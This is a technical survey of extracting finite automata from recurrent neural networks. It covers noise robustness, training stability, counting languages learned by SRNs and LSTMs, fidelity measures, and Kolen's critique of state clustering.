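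The result for 1,000 states is harder to explain at the output unit. At H = 6.1 each leftover is around 0.04, so a thousand of them add up to about 40, but the output unit can tolerate a net disturbance of less than 0.5. It can be right only if the leftovers with positive and negative weights almost cancel, which requires the numbers of positively and negatively weighted states to differ by no more than about ten. If a coin toss decided which states accept, the difference would usually be larger than that. The report does not discuss this cancellation. Its theorem on very large automata requires H to grow without limit to guarantee correct classification, so the constant value of about 6 should not be taken as a rule for large networks.

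### What noise requires

Programming a network with large weights is one way to make it compute an automaton reliably. In *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, Casey (1996) proved a theorem about all networks, programmed or trained, that compute an automaton robustly, meaning that they give the right answers even if noise of limited size disturbs the state vector at every step. As Carrasco and colleagues summarise it, the space of state vectors must contain a separate closed region for each state of the automaton, and each region must have a non-empty interior, so that it is more than a point or a thin line. The region for state B, for example, can consist of all vectors from which the network gives the same answers as the automaton started in B.

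Noise turns each vector into a small cloud of possible vectors. Two strings are distinguishable if some continuation makes one grammatical and the other ungrammatical. If their clouds overlapped, noise could take both strings to the same vector, and the network would then misclassify one of them after that continuation. The clouds of distinguishable strings must therefore be disjoint.

This also limits the number of states. If noise can change each of four units by up to 0.1 in either direction, each cloud fills a cube with sides of 0.2. All the cubes must fit inside a larger one with sides of 1.2, since noise can push activations slightly below 0 or above 1. The larger cube has room for at most 6⁴ = 1,296 of them, so the network can distinguish at most that many states. Less noise allows more states, but the number stays finite, so the network can only recognise a regular language.

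Casey had stated this consequence as a corollary in 1996, but his proof was faulty. In *Correction to Proof* (1998), he explained that it had relied on a more general result than the theorem he had stated. The same year, Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen showed that even an arbitrarily small amount of noise reduces a broad class of analog computers to the power of finite automata. According to Carrasco and colleagues, Maass and Orponen also proved that an analog network can imitate any network of on-off units despite bounded noise. Analog networks with bounded noise can therefore recognize every regular language but no others.

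The weight H determines how much noise the latch in D's unit can withstand. Suppose noise pushes the unit upwards by up to r at every step while it is storing a 0. The unit stays low forever if some m below 0.5 satisfies h(m) + r ≤ m. The largest such r is the widest gap between m and h(m) for m below 0.5. At H = 8 this gap is 0.13, so disturbances of up to 0.13 per symbol can never flip the stored bit.

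Gaussian noise has no upper limit, however small its typical size. In 1999 Maass and Eduardo Sontag proved that networks with such noise cannot recognise all regular languages, and "no 000" is one of those they cannot recognise. Suppose that at every step, whatever the current vector is, there is at least a 1% chance that noise draws the next vector from one common distribution, which makes the history irrelevant. Then the difference between the outputs after 000 followed by 1s and after the same 1s alone shrinks by at least 1% with every symbol. After 1,000 symbols, less than a 20,000th of it is left. Such networks can therefore recognise only languages in which a fixed number of final symbols decides whether a string belongs.

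The theorem matters less for practical tests because the chance of losing the bit can be extremely small. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01, a latch with H = 8 can lose its bit only if a disturbance exceeds 13 standard deviations, which has a probability below 10^−38 at each step. A test on strings of length 1,000 would almost certainly not distinguish this noise from bounded noise.

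### Why training seldom finds stable states

Omlin and Giles stressed that they had proved only that stable networks exist, not that training can find them. One obstacle is that the training strings may be too short for the drift to cause much error. The network in the first table is still far from failing after fifteen 1s, so training on strings of at most 15 symbols would produce almost no error with which to correct the drift.

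A second obstacle is the conflict between storing information and learning from it, which also limits how large H can be in a programmed network that still has to learn. The slope of the map at an attractor must be below 1 for small deviations to shrink, and the same slope shrinks the error at every step back. The table gives both effects for the latch:

| H | Largest noise per symbol that the latch withstands | Share of the error left after 20 steps back |
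|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | 0.0035 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.03 | 0.007% |
| 6 | 0.07 | less than one part in 100 million |
| 8 | 0.13 | less than one part in 10^15 |

Yoshua Bengio, Patrice Simard and Paolo Frasconi (1994) showed in *Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* that if any recurrent network stores information so that it resists noise, the influence of early inputs on the gradient shrinks exponentially with distance. The total gradient need not be small, because recent symbols still contribute to it, but their contribution outweighs that of the early symbols, so the weights change to suit the recent ones. The failure on the embedded Reber grammar also came from Elman's one-step gradient, which omits the contribution of early symbols altogether. The full gradient includes that contribution, but after twenty steps through a firm latch it is practically zero.

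The usual answer was to train on the shortest strings first. Omlin and Giles did this because of the problems Bengio and his co-authors described. For "no 000", the rejected string 0001 is enough to show that the network must stay in D after reading a 1.

This may explain why training sometimes does produce stable states. Manolios and Fanelli found that with enough training their networks could become true finite automata, because attractors had formed. Continued training on short strings pushes the outputs closer to 0 and 1, which usually makes the weights larger, and larger weights turn a slow drift into an attractor without any training on long strings. Merrill and Tsilivis's observation that further training compresses the state space fits this account. But a researcher who stops training as soon as the network gets the training strings right may stop below the threshold.

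### Making the states discrete during training

Several groups changed the network or its training to obtain stable states more reliably. In *Learning Finite State Machines with Self-Clustering Recurrent Networks* (1993), Zheng Zeng, Rodney Goodman and Padhraic Smyth reported that the clusters in second-order networks became unstable as strings grew longer. They used the most direct method, a step function in the feedback loop that let each unit pass on only one of two values. A network with four such units has at most 16 state vectors, and its states cannot drift because the step function immediately removes every small deviation. The network is a finite automaton from the start of training, so reading its states requires no grid or clusters.

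A step function has a slope of zero except at the jump, so ordinary gradient training cannot work. Zeng and his colleagues used the step function when running the network and the slope of a smooth sigmoid when computing the weight changes. They called the result a pseudo-gradient. It is not the gradient of the network's error, so a small weight change based on it may increase the error. In their experiments, the network with the step function still learned about as well as the original one, and its states remained stable on long strings.

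In 1994 Das and Mozer proposed a gentler version, called DOLCE, in *A Unified Gradient-Descent/Clustering Architecture for Finite State Machine Induction*. DOLCE assumes that the task requires a finite set of states, and that the network's state vector is one of these plus noise caused by inaccurate weights. After each symbol, it estimates which clean state the noisy vector came from and passes that on, and it adjusts the clusters during training along with the weights. In a simplified version with one unit and clusters at 0.1 and 0.9, each with a standard deviation of 0.2, an activation of 0.3 is about 55 times as likely to come from the first cluster as from the second. The average of the two centres, weighted by these odds, is 0.11, so the correction removes more than nine tenths of the deviation from 0.1.

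Das and Mozer reported that DOLCE classified new strings significantly better than earlier neural networks for the task, but it does not avoid the conflict between storage and learning. In the simplified version, a change of 0.01 in the activation changes the corrected value by less than 0.003, so an error passed back through the correction shrinks by the same factor. *State-Regularized Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) applies DOLCE's idea to LSTMs and GRUs by making the network move between a limited number of learned centres.

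Kam-Chuen Jim, Lee Giles and Bill Horne instead added noise to the weights during training. When the noise is small, the average squared error is roughly the ordinary error plus a term that grows with the output's sensitivity to the weights. Training reduces both, and it can reduce the sensitivity by keeping the units close to 0 or 1, where the sigmoid is nearly flat. In *An Analysis of Noise in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), their analysis led them to predict that adding fresh noise at every time step would work best. They tested the various kinds of noise on Tomita's language 5 and the most promising kind on a random automaton with six states, and found that a suitable amount could improve both convergence and accuracy on new strings. They cautioned that units near 0 or 1 suit automata but that the effect on other problems was unclear.

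Other methods acted directly on the weights or the sigmoid. Arai and Nakano made the sigmoid steeper during training, arguing that a network becomes a stable automaton once the steepness passes some finite value. Carrasco and colleagues object that this argument is only intuitive, not a rigorous proof. Kremer, Ñeco and Forcada used some of the stability conditions of Carrasco and colleagues to constrain training.

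### Stability across training runs

More recent tests mostly check whether different training runs lead to the same automaton. For *Stability Analysis of Various Symbolic Rule Extraction Methods from Recurrent Neural Network* (2024), Ankur Mali and colleagues, including Giles, trained 3,600 networks of four types on the seven Tomita languages and four languages of nested brackets, using ten random seeds. They extracted automata both by clustering and with L\*.

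When the networks had learned a Tomita language perfectly, L\* and clustering did about equally well. With partly trained networks, L\* produced more than 100 states for languages 5 and 6, while clustering produced close to the correct number. Unstable states in the partly trained networks would explain this difference, because L\* reproduces whatever language the network accepts, including its errors, while a small number of clusters can hide them. Second-order networks gave the most consistent automata of the four network types.

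If networks trained from ten different seeds all yield the same automaton, that is good evidence that the training data determine the language. It is weaker evidence that any of the networks would still be in the right state after a thousand symbols, because clustering can extract the correct automaton even from a network whose states drift.

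## Recognizing a network whose language is not regular

Extraction gives a finite automaton whether or not the network behaves like one, because a grid or a clustering allows only finitely many states. Pollack checked his networks by counting their states at finer and finer resolution. His program searched from the initial state vector, as the grid method does, and counted at most one vector in each cube of side ε. If the vectors form a few tight clusters, the count levels off once the cubes are small enough to separate them. For the network trained on Tomita's strings for language 7, the count kept growing as ε shrank.

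The rate at which the count grows as ε shrinks gives a dimension. Halving ε leaves the count unchanged for a finite set of points, doubles it for a line and quadruples it for a surface. Pollack estimated a dimension of 1.4 for this network, so each halving multiplies the count by about 2.6. He took the fractional value as good evidence that the set of states was a fractal, a shape that shows new detail at every scale.

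### Why the states can form a fractal

One unit is enough to produce such a set. Suppose the unit starts at x = 0, and a 0 changes its value from x to x/3 while a 1 changes it to x/3 + 2/3. After a 0 the value lies in the lowest third of the range, and after a 1 in the highest third. Within each third, the symbol before that determines whether the value lies in the lowest or the highest ninth, and so on. The set of reachable values therefore consists of two copies of itself, each a third of the size. Its dimension is log 2 / log 3, or about 0.63.

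The mathematician Michael Barnsley had used families of maps like these, called iterated function systems, to draw ferns and other fractals. Pollack's plots of state vectors reminded him of Barnsley's pictures. Pollack pointed out that without the sigmoid, a second-order network applies one such map for each symbol, so processing all possible strings applies the maps in every order.

A network with a fractal set of states can still recognize a regular language. If the one-unit network accepts when x is above 0.5, it accepts exactly the strings that end in 1, which a two-state automaton can also do. Nearly all the detail in x records earlier symbols, which do not affect whether the string is accepted.

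Pollack's recognizer for balanced parentheses, also with one unit, does need infinitely many states. The value z starts at 1. An opening parenthesis halves it. A closing one doubles it, unless z is 1, in which case z becomes 0 and stays there. The network accepts if z ends above 0.75. On (()) the values are 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, so it accepts. On ())( they are 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, so it rejects. At nesting depth d the value is 1/2^d, and no two depths are equivalent because each needs a different number of closing parentheses to balance the string.

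By Pollack's count, halving ε adds only one state, so this set has dimension zero. The dimension can therefore be positive when the language is regular and zero when it isn't. To find out whether a language is regular, one has to count the states that the network treats differently.

Pollack hypothesised, without proof, that the class of a network's language depends on where its accept threshold cuts the set of states. He expected a regular language if the cut falls between separate points or cycles, and a context-free language if it passes through a self-similar region. A finite automaton can recognise a context-free language if it has a stack, a memory from which it can read only the most recent item. He expected a cut through a chaotic region to give a context-sensitive language, which can require more than one stack.

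### Testing whether a trained network is regular

Blair and Pollack counted only distinguishable states. Their second-order network had two state units and 17 adjustable numbers, which included the starting vector and the line between accepted and rejected vectors. They laid a lattice of r × r points over the square of possible state vectors and rounded every result of F0 and F1 to the nearest lattice point. This turns the network into a finite automaton, which they minimized by the splitting procedure from the first section. If the network's language is regular, the minimized automaton should stop growing as the lattice gets finer. They compared r = 200 with r = 500 on networks that had just learned Tomita's training strings:

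| Language | States at r = 200 | States at r = 500 | After further training | Tomita's automaton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | | 2 |
| 2 | 341 | 881 | not regular after 10,000 epochs | 3 |
| 3 | 272 | 808 | not regular after 10,000 epochs | 5 |
| 4 ("no 000") | 2,052 | 7,248 | 4 states at both | 4 |
| 5 | 21 | 7 | | 4 |
| 6 | 7,123 | 39,200 | 3 states at both | 3 |
| 7 | 264 | 806 | not regular after 10,000 epochs | 5 |

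They took the drop from 21 states to 7 for language 5 as a sign that the network had learned a regular language, which only the finer lattice could resolve. Because the automaton still has seven states after minimization, it does not recognise Tomita's language, so the network had learned a different regular language that fits the same strings.

The network for "no 000" became regular in a single epoch. After epoch 371 the finer lattice gave an automaton of up to 2,564 states. The next epoch moved the weights a total distance of 0.004, and the procedure then stopped after three rounds with the correct four states. Pollack's parity network had changed just as suddenly.

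Blair and Pollack called these results strong evidence but not proof, and the test can err in both directions. At r = 200 the lattice points are about 0.01 apart, so rounding cancels any drift of less than 0.005 per symbol and can make a leaking state look stable. A count that grows from 264 to 806 may also belong to a regular language whose automaton has thousands of states.

Finite automata can be used to establish exact facts about a network even when its language is not regular. Blair and Pollack described the network for language 2 with a series of nondeterministic automata, each more detailed than the one before. From the second, they could establish that the network rejects every string ending in 1, and from the third, that it accepts 10, 1010 and all longer repetitions of 10. Both facts are also true of Tomita's language. If an automaton in such a series is deterministic, it matches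 the network exactly.

A network can fit data from a regular language with a more complicated language because training only has to put the vectors of about twenty strings on the correct sides of a line. The two maps then determine where the vectors of all other strings fall. For the network's language to be regular, each map must also send every region into a single region, however long the string is, and a few short strings are a weak test of this. Blair and Pollack concluded that the languages that are simple for a network may not be the ones that are simple for an automaton. They suggested that a more comprehensive training set might prevent the odd solutions.

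They also argued that 17 numbers describe a language about as compactly as a small automaton does, and that neither generalization is better supported by the data. This seems to overstate how compact the network's description is. A change of 0.004 in the weights altered the language of the "no 000" network, so specifying its original language would require weights given to several decimal places, whereas a transition table needs no decimals.

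### How two units count

Non-regular languages appeared by accident in these experiments, but other researchers deliberately chose one, the standard example a^n b^n from the first section, in which some number of a's is followed by equally many b's. Some groups gave the network an external stack for such tasks. Wiles and Elman (1995), in *Learning to count without a counter*, used a plain recurrent network with two hidden units and trained it to predict the next symbol in a stream of strings such as aabbabaaabbb. No network can predict when the first b of a string will appear, but one that has counted the a's can predict the remaining b's and the a that begins the next string.

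Both units oscillated, although Wiles and Elman had expected one of them to rise or fall steadily with each a. The first unit swung back and forth in ever smaller steps while the network read a's. The second swung in ever larger steps while the network read b's, until the last b took it across a threshold. Wiles and Elman compared this to winding up a spring and letting it unwind.

Wiles, Blair and Bodén describe one trained network in *Representation Beyond Finite States*. Its map for a has an attracting fixed point at (0.44, 0.03), and near that point each a multiplies the deviation from it by about −0.775. Its map for b has a repelling fixed point at (0.05, 0.41), near which each b multiplies the deviation by about −1.36.

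A simplified version ignores the curve of the sigmoid and assumes that the first b hands the deviation on to the second unit. With a starting deviation of 1, the string aaabbb gives:

| Symbol | a | a | a | b | b | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | −0.775 | 0.601 | −0.465 | 0.633 | −0.861 | 1.171 |

If the network predicts a new string whenever the deviation during the b's exceeds 1.03, it is correct in this example, for ab, where the deviation ends at 1.054, and for every other n up to 12. The final deviation grows by about 5% with each extra pair because the product of 0.775 and 1.36 is 1.054, not 1. At n = 13 the deviation passes 1.03 two b's too early, so the network predicts a new string before the old one has ended.

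The negative signs help because they put the second-last b on the other side of the fixed point. The b most easily confused with the last one is then two steps back, where the deviation is smaller by a factor of 1.36², or 1.85. With positive factors it would be one step back, where the deviation is only 1.36 times smaller, and the same network would fail at n = 7. Wiles and colleagues report that networks sometimes learned the version without oscillation, and that these typically generalized less well.

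If the two factors were exact reciprocals, the simplified network could count forever, given unlimited precision. But the deviation is 0.006 after 20 a's and about three millionths after 50, so any bounded noise of the kind Casey considered limits n.

### How often training finds the counter

Wiles and Elman trained twenty networks on strings with n from 1 to 11, most of them short. After a million symbols, nine networks had learned the language up to n = 7, and one of these reached n = 11. The other eleven had learned to predict whatever symbol they had just read. After two million symbols, four networks were correct up to n = 12, beyond the training range, and one up to n = 18. After three million, none was correct beyond n = 11, because the successful ones had lost their solution. Further groups of twenty gave similar results. When Wiles and Elman adjusted the best network's recurrent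 weights slightly by hand, it counted to n = 85, so the two units could represent a far better counter than training had found.

Rodriguez, Wiles and Elman developed the analysis by fixed points and matching rates that the worked example follows in *A recurrent neural network that learns to count* (1999). Paul Rodriguez extended this analysis to tasks in which a network must also copy and store a count in *Simple Recurrent Networks Learn Context-Free and Context-Sensitive Languages by Counting* (2001).

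Bodén, Wiles and colleagues did the largest set of runs in *Learning to predict a context-free language* (1999). They trained 47 networks for each combination of settings, on strings up to n = 10, and counted a run as successful if the network was correct up to n = 12 within 20,000 strings. About 20% of runs succeeded on average, and 60% with the best settings. Success was much rarer when they propagated the error back five steps or fewer, so they doubted that Elman's one-step gradient could find the solution at all. All of the roughly 200 successful networks they examined used oscillating units.

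They also explained why networks lose the solution. The first unit must contract slowly to keep many different counts distinct. After ten a's, a factor of −0.775 leaves 8% of the deviation, while −0.5 would leave only 0.1%. So the factor for a has to be just inside −1 and the factor for b just outside it. At −1 the unit changes from settling to alternating forever, the same bifurcation that made Pollack's parity network work. Close to this boundary, the error changes steeply and irregularly with the weights. Bodén and colleagues saw the weights move smoothly towards the solution, begin to fluctuate near it, and then jump away after one large update.

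One remedy was to train the network without the gradient, using hill climbing as Tomita had but applying it to the network's weights. According to Wiles and colleagues, this method learned a^n b^n stably and reached n = 49. Copying some weights from a successful network was less dependable. In *Inductive Bias in Context-Free Language Learning*, Tonkes, Blair and Wiles found that fixing similar sets of weights could have very different effects on learning.

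The language a^n b^n c^n is context-sensitive, and a single stack cannot handle it because checking the b's against the a's uses up the count. The oscillating solution extends to this language. In a second-order network with two state units, the b's reverse the oscillation produced by the a's while building up another for the c's to reverse. The factors in one such network were −0.725 for a, −1.42 and −0.762 for b, and −1.34 for c, so each contraction is nearly canceled by an expansion. Bodén and Wiles (2000), in *Context-free and context-sensitive dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, studied these networks after training them on n up to 10. Their best networks were correct up to n = 12 in 8% of the trials. Chalup and Blair (2003) also described the success rate of gradient training on such languages as generally low, and tested hill climbing with gradually harder strings to raise it.

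### Counting with LSTM cells

A long short-term memory (LSTM) network has cells that add to their previous value instead of squashing it, and gates that control what enters a cell, what leaves it and when it resets. In *Long Short-Term Memory Learns Context Free and Context Sensitive Languages* (2001), Gers and Schmidhuber reported that LSTM networks did better on these languages than earlier recurrent networks.

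A cell can count by going up one step for each a and down one step for each b. Suppose it goes up by 1 and down by 1.02, and the network predicts the end of the string when the value drops below zero. After n a's and n b's the value is −0.02n, so the network correctly predicts the end for every n. One b earlier the value is 1.02 − 0.02n, which stays above zero up to n = 50. With a mismatch of one part in ten thousand, it would stay above zero up to n = 10,000. Unlike the oscillator's deviations, the counts stay a full step apart however large n is. For a^n b^n c^n, one cell compares the a's with the b's and another compares the b's with the c's.

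Unlike a latch, the cell does not shrink noise or the error passed back through it. The error can therefore reach early symbols during training, but noise accumulates in the cell.

Gers, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2002), in *Learning Context Sensitive Languages with LSTM Trained with Kalman Filters*, tested how far networks generalize beyond their training strings on a^n b^n c^n, with ten networks per setting. With ordinary gradient training on n up to 10, and at suitable learning rates, 90% to 100% of the networks learned the training strings. These networks were correct up to n = 28 on average and n = 52 at best. Training on n up to 40 was enough for every string up to n = 500, the longest they tested. They then tried a Kalman filter, which uses the whole history of errors to set each weight change. In one setting, all ten networks learned from about 2,000 strings with n up to 10 and were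 correct up to n = 434 on average. A network in another setting was correct up to n = 10,000.

Networks learned much less reliably without short strings. When the training set contained only the strings with n = 20 and n = 21, at most 30% of the networks learned the language by gradient descent, and at most 90% learned it with the Kalman filter.

Gers and Schmidhuber claimed that LSTMs were, to the best of their knowledge, the first recurrent networks to learn a context-sensitive language. Bodén and Wiles (2002), in *On learning context-free and context-sensitive languages*, replied that second-order networks could also learn one, by a different mechanism. Schmidhuber, Gers and Eck (2002), in *Learning Nonregular Languages*, replied to Rodriguez that his simple networks often failed to learn even their training strings. The simple networks do count beyond their training range, but only slightly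 and in a minority of runs.

That ranking is still the best answer to how reliably networks learn to count, though nearly all the evidence is from 1995 to 2002. LSTMs usually learn to count to several times the length of their training strings, and how far they get varies a lot between runs. An informal repetition of the LSTM experiments, cybertronai's *anbn anbncn*, found the same. Its network for a^n b^n c^n was correct up to n = 29, wrong at 30 and right again at 31, a gap that an exact counting rule would not produce.

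A stack also does more than count. A network with one counter for round brackets and one for square brackets would accept ([)], where the brackets close in the wrong order. A theorem of Chomsky and Schützenberger makes two types of bracket the hard case for all context-free languages, and *Evaluating the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Context-Free Grammars* (2018) used this theorem to justify testing LSTMs on two types of bracket.

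A network with finite precision is a finite automaton, so strictly speaking its language is always regular. Wiles and colleagues point out that the same is true of a computer with four gigabytes of memory, yet nobody describes a computer by listing its states. They estimate that an automaton for the network that counted to 49 would need about 100 states. They describe the same network using only the directions in which it contracts and expands and the fact that the two rates match.

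## Judging whether the automaton explains the network

Wiles and colleagues described their counting network both as an automaton and as a pair of matching rates. Both descriptions predict how the network behaves up to a count of 49, so we can't choose between them by checking their agreement with it. An extracted automaton can agree with the true language, with the network's outputs, or with the states the network passes through, and it can do well on one of these and badly on another.

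### Accuracy and fidelity

In 1995 Andrews, Diederich and Tickle proposed criteria for judging rules extracted from neural networks, and Jacobsson applied them to automata. Accuracy is how often the automaton agrees with the true language on new strings. Fidelity is how often it agrees with the network it was extracted from. Consistency is the extent to which different networks trained on the same task give equivalent automata, which is unrelated to whether an automaton is consistent with the training strings. Comprehensibility is how easy the automaton is to read, which in practice mostly means how few states it has.

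The hand-made two-unit network for "no 000", used earlier to illustrate the grid search, shows how an automaton's accuracy and fidelity can differ. After reading about seven 1s in a row, this network loses the information that 000 has occurred. It therefore accepts about 6% of random strings of 200 symbols, practically all of them wrongly. The four-state automaton extracted at q = 3 rejects these strings, so its accuracy is 100% and its fidelity 94%. An automaton that reproduced the defect exactly would describe the network better, with a fidelity of 100%, although its accuracy as a grammar would be only 94%.

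A machine that rejects everything would also reach 94% fidelity on this test, because the network rejects 94% of the strings. Fidelity, like accuracy, depends on the choice of test strings. The test has to include strings without 000 to distinguish the four-state automaton from the machine that always rejects, and strings with long runs of 1s after 000 to distinguish the automaton from the network.

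If an automaton and a network can only accept or reject each string, they disagree on exactly the strings that one classifies correctly and the other doesn't. Their disagreement rate is therefore at least the difference between their error rates and at most the sum. Omlin and Giles's automata misclassified 0.02% of strings of length 100 and their networks misclassified 4.61%, so the two must have disagreed on about 4.6% of those strings. When an automaton makes fewer errors than its network on long strings, it is unfaithful to the network there by at least the difference in their error rates.

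The error rates of a network and its extracted automaton are a much weaker guide to how often the two agree when both rates are high. The networks that predicted exchange rates were wrong about 47% of the time. If an automaton extracted from one of them were also wrong 47% of the time, the two might agree on every day or on as few as 6% of days.

Jacobsson wrote in 2006 that no study had tested the fidelity of extracted automata separately from their accuracy. Most researchers had worked with networks that had learned their language almost perfectly, and for these the two measures give nearly the same result. He thought accuracy was the right measure when a network is trained only to find the grammar, and fidelity when the purpose is to explain the network, find its errors or verify it for a safety-critical use. If the network has learned the language badly, an automaton that is faithful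 to it must also be inaccurate.

### Small automata and repeatable ones

An extracted automaton may be small because the network's behaviour is simple or because the extraction method has left out irregularities. Jacobsson's method, CrySSMEx, keeps splitting states until the automaton reproduces the network's recorded behaviour, so the automaton's size gives some indication of how complex that behaviour is.

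Frank and Jacobsson (2010), in *Sentence-processing in echo state networks*, used it in this way. An echo state network is a recurrent network in which training sets only the output weights, while the input and recurrent weights keep their random starting values. They compared a standard echo state network with one whose input weights they had first adjusted to the training sentences. Both networks learned to predict the next word in sentences built from 26 words. The 5,000 training sentences never had a male noun such as "boys" as a subject or a female noun such as "girls" as an object. The 2,700 test sentences reversed these roles, as in "boys chase girls that men see". The adjusted network handled these sentences much better, and CrySSMEx extracted a concise, readable automaton from it. The automaton from the standard network was very large, because the method had to divide the network's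 space of state vectors into many fragments. A large automaton can thus accurately describe a network that generalizes poorly, and forcing it to be small would remove the evidence of poor generalization.

Consistency is also ambiguous. The minimal automaton of a language is unique, so any two networks that accept the same strings yield the same one, however differently they store their states. Vahed and Omlin's method and L\* don't use the state vectors. So even if an automaton agrees with the network on every string, its states may not correspond to anything inside the network.

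### Kolen's objection

The best-known criticism of extraction is *Fool's Gold* (1993) by John Kolen, who worked with Pollack at Ohio State University. Kolen started from the definition of a state that underlies the Myhill–Nerode theorem, under which two states are the same if and only if they produce the same outputs for all possible future inputs. Most extraction methods group state vectors by how close together they are, and Kolen argued that closeness can be a very poor predictor of future outputs.

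His example was a network with three state units that outputs A when the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. He started it from 1,000 points, all within 0.01 of a common centre. After one step the points had moved to another corner of the space and spread out in one direction, and all of them gave the output B. At the seventh step, some points gave A and others B for the first time. By the seventeenth they were spreading over a sheet, and by the fiftieth they covered the whole attractor. This sensitivity to initial conditions is one of the marks of chaos.

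Another of Kolen's examples doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops the whole-number part. Starting values of 0.300 and 0.301 lead to 0.600 and 0.112 after nine steps. Suppose the output is A below 0.5 and B otherwise, and the range is divided into ten equal cells. A grid search from 0.301 finds the values 0.301, 0.602, 0.204, 0.408 and 0.816, each in a new cell, and then 0.632, which is in the same cell as 0.602. The search stops there and returns a machine with five states. The machine gives the right output up to step six but the wrong one at step seven, where the true value is 0.528 and the machine has returned to the cell containing 0.408. A finer grid only delays the error, because every cell maps onto a stretch twice its width and so has at least two successors.

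Kolen noted that such a system looks nondeterministic to an observer who sees only the cells. He thought it very difficult, and probably intractable, to tell a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many.

Kolen's other argument concerns a dot that moves around a circle at constant speed. An observer looks at regular intervals and writes r if the dot is to the right of a dividing line and l if it is to the left. If the dot advances 55 degrees between looks, each half-turn contains three or four looks, and the record consists of the "sentences" rrrlll, rrrllll and rrrrlll in some order. Slower dots give longer runs. Kolen then pooled the sentences from dots moving at many speeds, as a linguist pools the speech of many speakers. The numbers of r's and l's in any sentence differ by at most one, but the runs can be any length, so the pooled language is context-free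 and not regular.

If the observer instead divides the circle into three parts, labelled r, c and l, the same dots give sentences in which three counts differ by at most one, and that language is context-sensitive. (Kolen infers this from the language being a union of context-sensitive languages. That reasoning doesn't suffice, but the conclusion is right.) Kolen and Pollack called this dependence on the observer the observers' paradox. In *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems* (1993) they concluded that neither the number of states nor the complexity class is an objective property of a physical system, since changing how, or how finely, the system is observed can change both.

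Kolen did not object to extraction as engineering. If someone uses a network only to find an automaton and then discards the network, its dynamics may not matter. He compared this to linear programming methods that reach a corner of the region of solutions by moving through its interior, whereas traditional learning algorithms search among the automata themselves. He was less impressed by Zeng, Goodman and Smyth, who had put a step function into the feedback loop. He wrote that their network's states cluster in the way a digital circuit's do, and that Angluin's algorithm already learned regular languages efficiently.

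### How far the objection reaches

Kolen built his three-unit network by hand instead of training it, and it reads no input. A network that classifies strings starts from one fixed vector, so only the vectors that strings can reach from it matter. Sensitivity to initial conditions need not change how the network classifies strings. For example, a network could track parity in one unit while three others run Kolen's chaotic process, in a way that affects neither the parity unit nor the output. Two vectors that agree in the parity unit are equivalent by Kolen's own definition, however far apart their other components drift. Clustering by distance would find many spurious states, but an automaton for the network's language would still need only two. Extraction fails when the divergence changes the network's output, as it did at the seventh step in Kolen's example.

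If a network follows an automaton reliably despite noise, Casey's theorem guarantees separate regions for the states, so the objection doesn't apply. Researchers can check these regions in a trained network. *Stability of Internal States in Recurrent Neural Networks Trained on Regular Languages* (2020) reports such a check on a network trained on Tomita's language 3. The network's state vectors formed eight clusters. The researchers set the recurrent layer to points in a cluster, fed in one symbol, and looked at where the results fell. For each cluster and symbol, all the results fell in a single cluster. The doubling map violates this condition at every cell width. If the condition held for every point of eight bounded regions, it would hold for strings of any length, since each step would begin in one of those regions. But the clusters consist of points the network had produced, and a longer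 string might produce a point outside them.

Other trained networks resemble Kolen's example, although nobody chose their weights to make extraction difficult. They include the networks of Blair and Pollack whose automata kept growing as the lattice became finer.

The rotating dot is a weaker argument. A single dot at a fixed speed produces at most three sentences, which a finite automaton can list. The context-free language appears only when Kolen pools infinitely many dots at ever slower speeds, whereas extraction deals with one network with fixed weights. Jacobsson also reports Peter Tiňo's objection that the dot moves continuously and the observer divides time as well as space, whereas a recurrent network already moves in steps. Jacobsson adds that the underlying problem remains, because different ways of dividing a continuous space can still give different results.

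An observer of a network that accepts or rejects strings has less freedom than Kolen's observer. The experimenter fixes the alphabet and the accept threshold before training, so the set of accepted strings doesn't depend on how anyone later divides the state vectors. The division affects only the extracted automaton, which one can test against the network's decisions. The observer's choices matter more for networks that predict the next symbol. If Cleeremans's group had set the threshold for a legal letter at 0.5 instead of 0.3, the same network would have ruled out many legal letters, and its language would have been different.

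Jacobsson argued that a researcher who extracts a finite automaton has already chosen to describe the network that way, so the useful question is how well the automaton approximates the network. He conceded that there was still no settled way to tell whether an error came from a poor division of the network's state space into regions or from the network's language not being regular.

### Clusters in untrained networks

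Kolen's second paper, *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space* (1994), challenged the evidence for learned states by explaining the clusters that Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland had already noticed in untrained networks. Kolen drew the weights of an SRN with two hidden units from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then ran it, untrained, on all Reber strings of up to eight letters. The state vectors clustered by the last two letters read. A second-order network with random weights also organised its states by recent letters.

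This happens because the networks are usually contractive, meaning that each symbol brings any two state vectors closer together. More than 99% of two-unit networks are contractive when their weights are drawn as Kolen drew them. If each step multiplies distances by at most C, two strings that end in the same k symbols lead to vectors at most C^k·√N apart in a network with N units. With 16 units and C = 0.6, a shared ending of five symbols brings the vectors within about 0.3 of each other, and one of ten symbols within about 0.02.

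In the Reber grammar, the last two letters determine the position in the diagram. An untrained network therefore already has a separate group of vectors for each position, and Kolen pointed out that one can always construct an output function that labels these groups correctly. He said the clustering was the most cited "discovery" credited to training, but that it does not depend on training.

This goes too far, because training changes which vectors lie together. An untrained network groups strings by their most recent letters, so strings ending in SS and XS lie close together although they reach positions 1 and 5 in the grammar. After training, the network of Cleeremans and his colleagues grouped strings by position, and the remaining subdivisions by letter within those groups appear to be left over from the untrained arrangement. The embedded Reber grammar is a harder test, since the first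 letter cannot be inferred from the last few.

In "no 000", the last two symbols determine whether a string is in state A, B or C, as long as 000 has not occurred. An untrained contracting network already separates these three states, so a plot of its state vectors for accepted strings would look like evidence of learning. Only D, the state reached once 000 has occurred, requires remembering more than the recent symbols. Evidence of learning in this language would be that the vectors after 000 followed by many 1s remain separate from the vectors after the same 1s alone.

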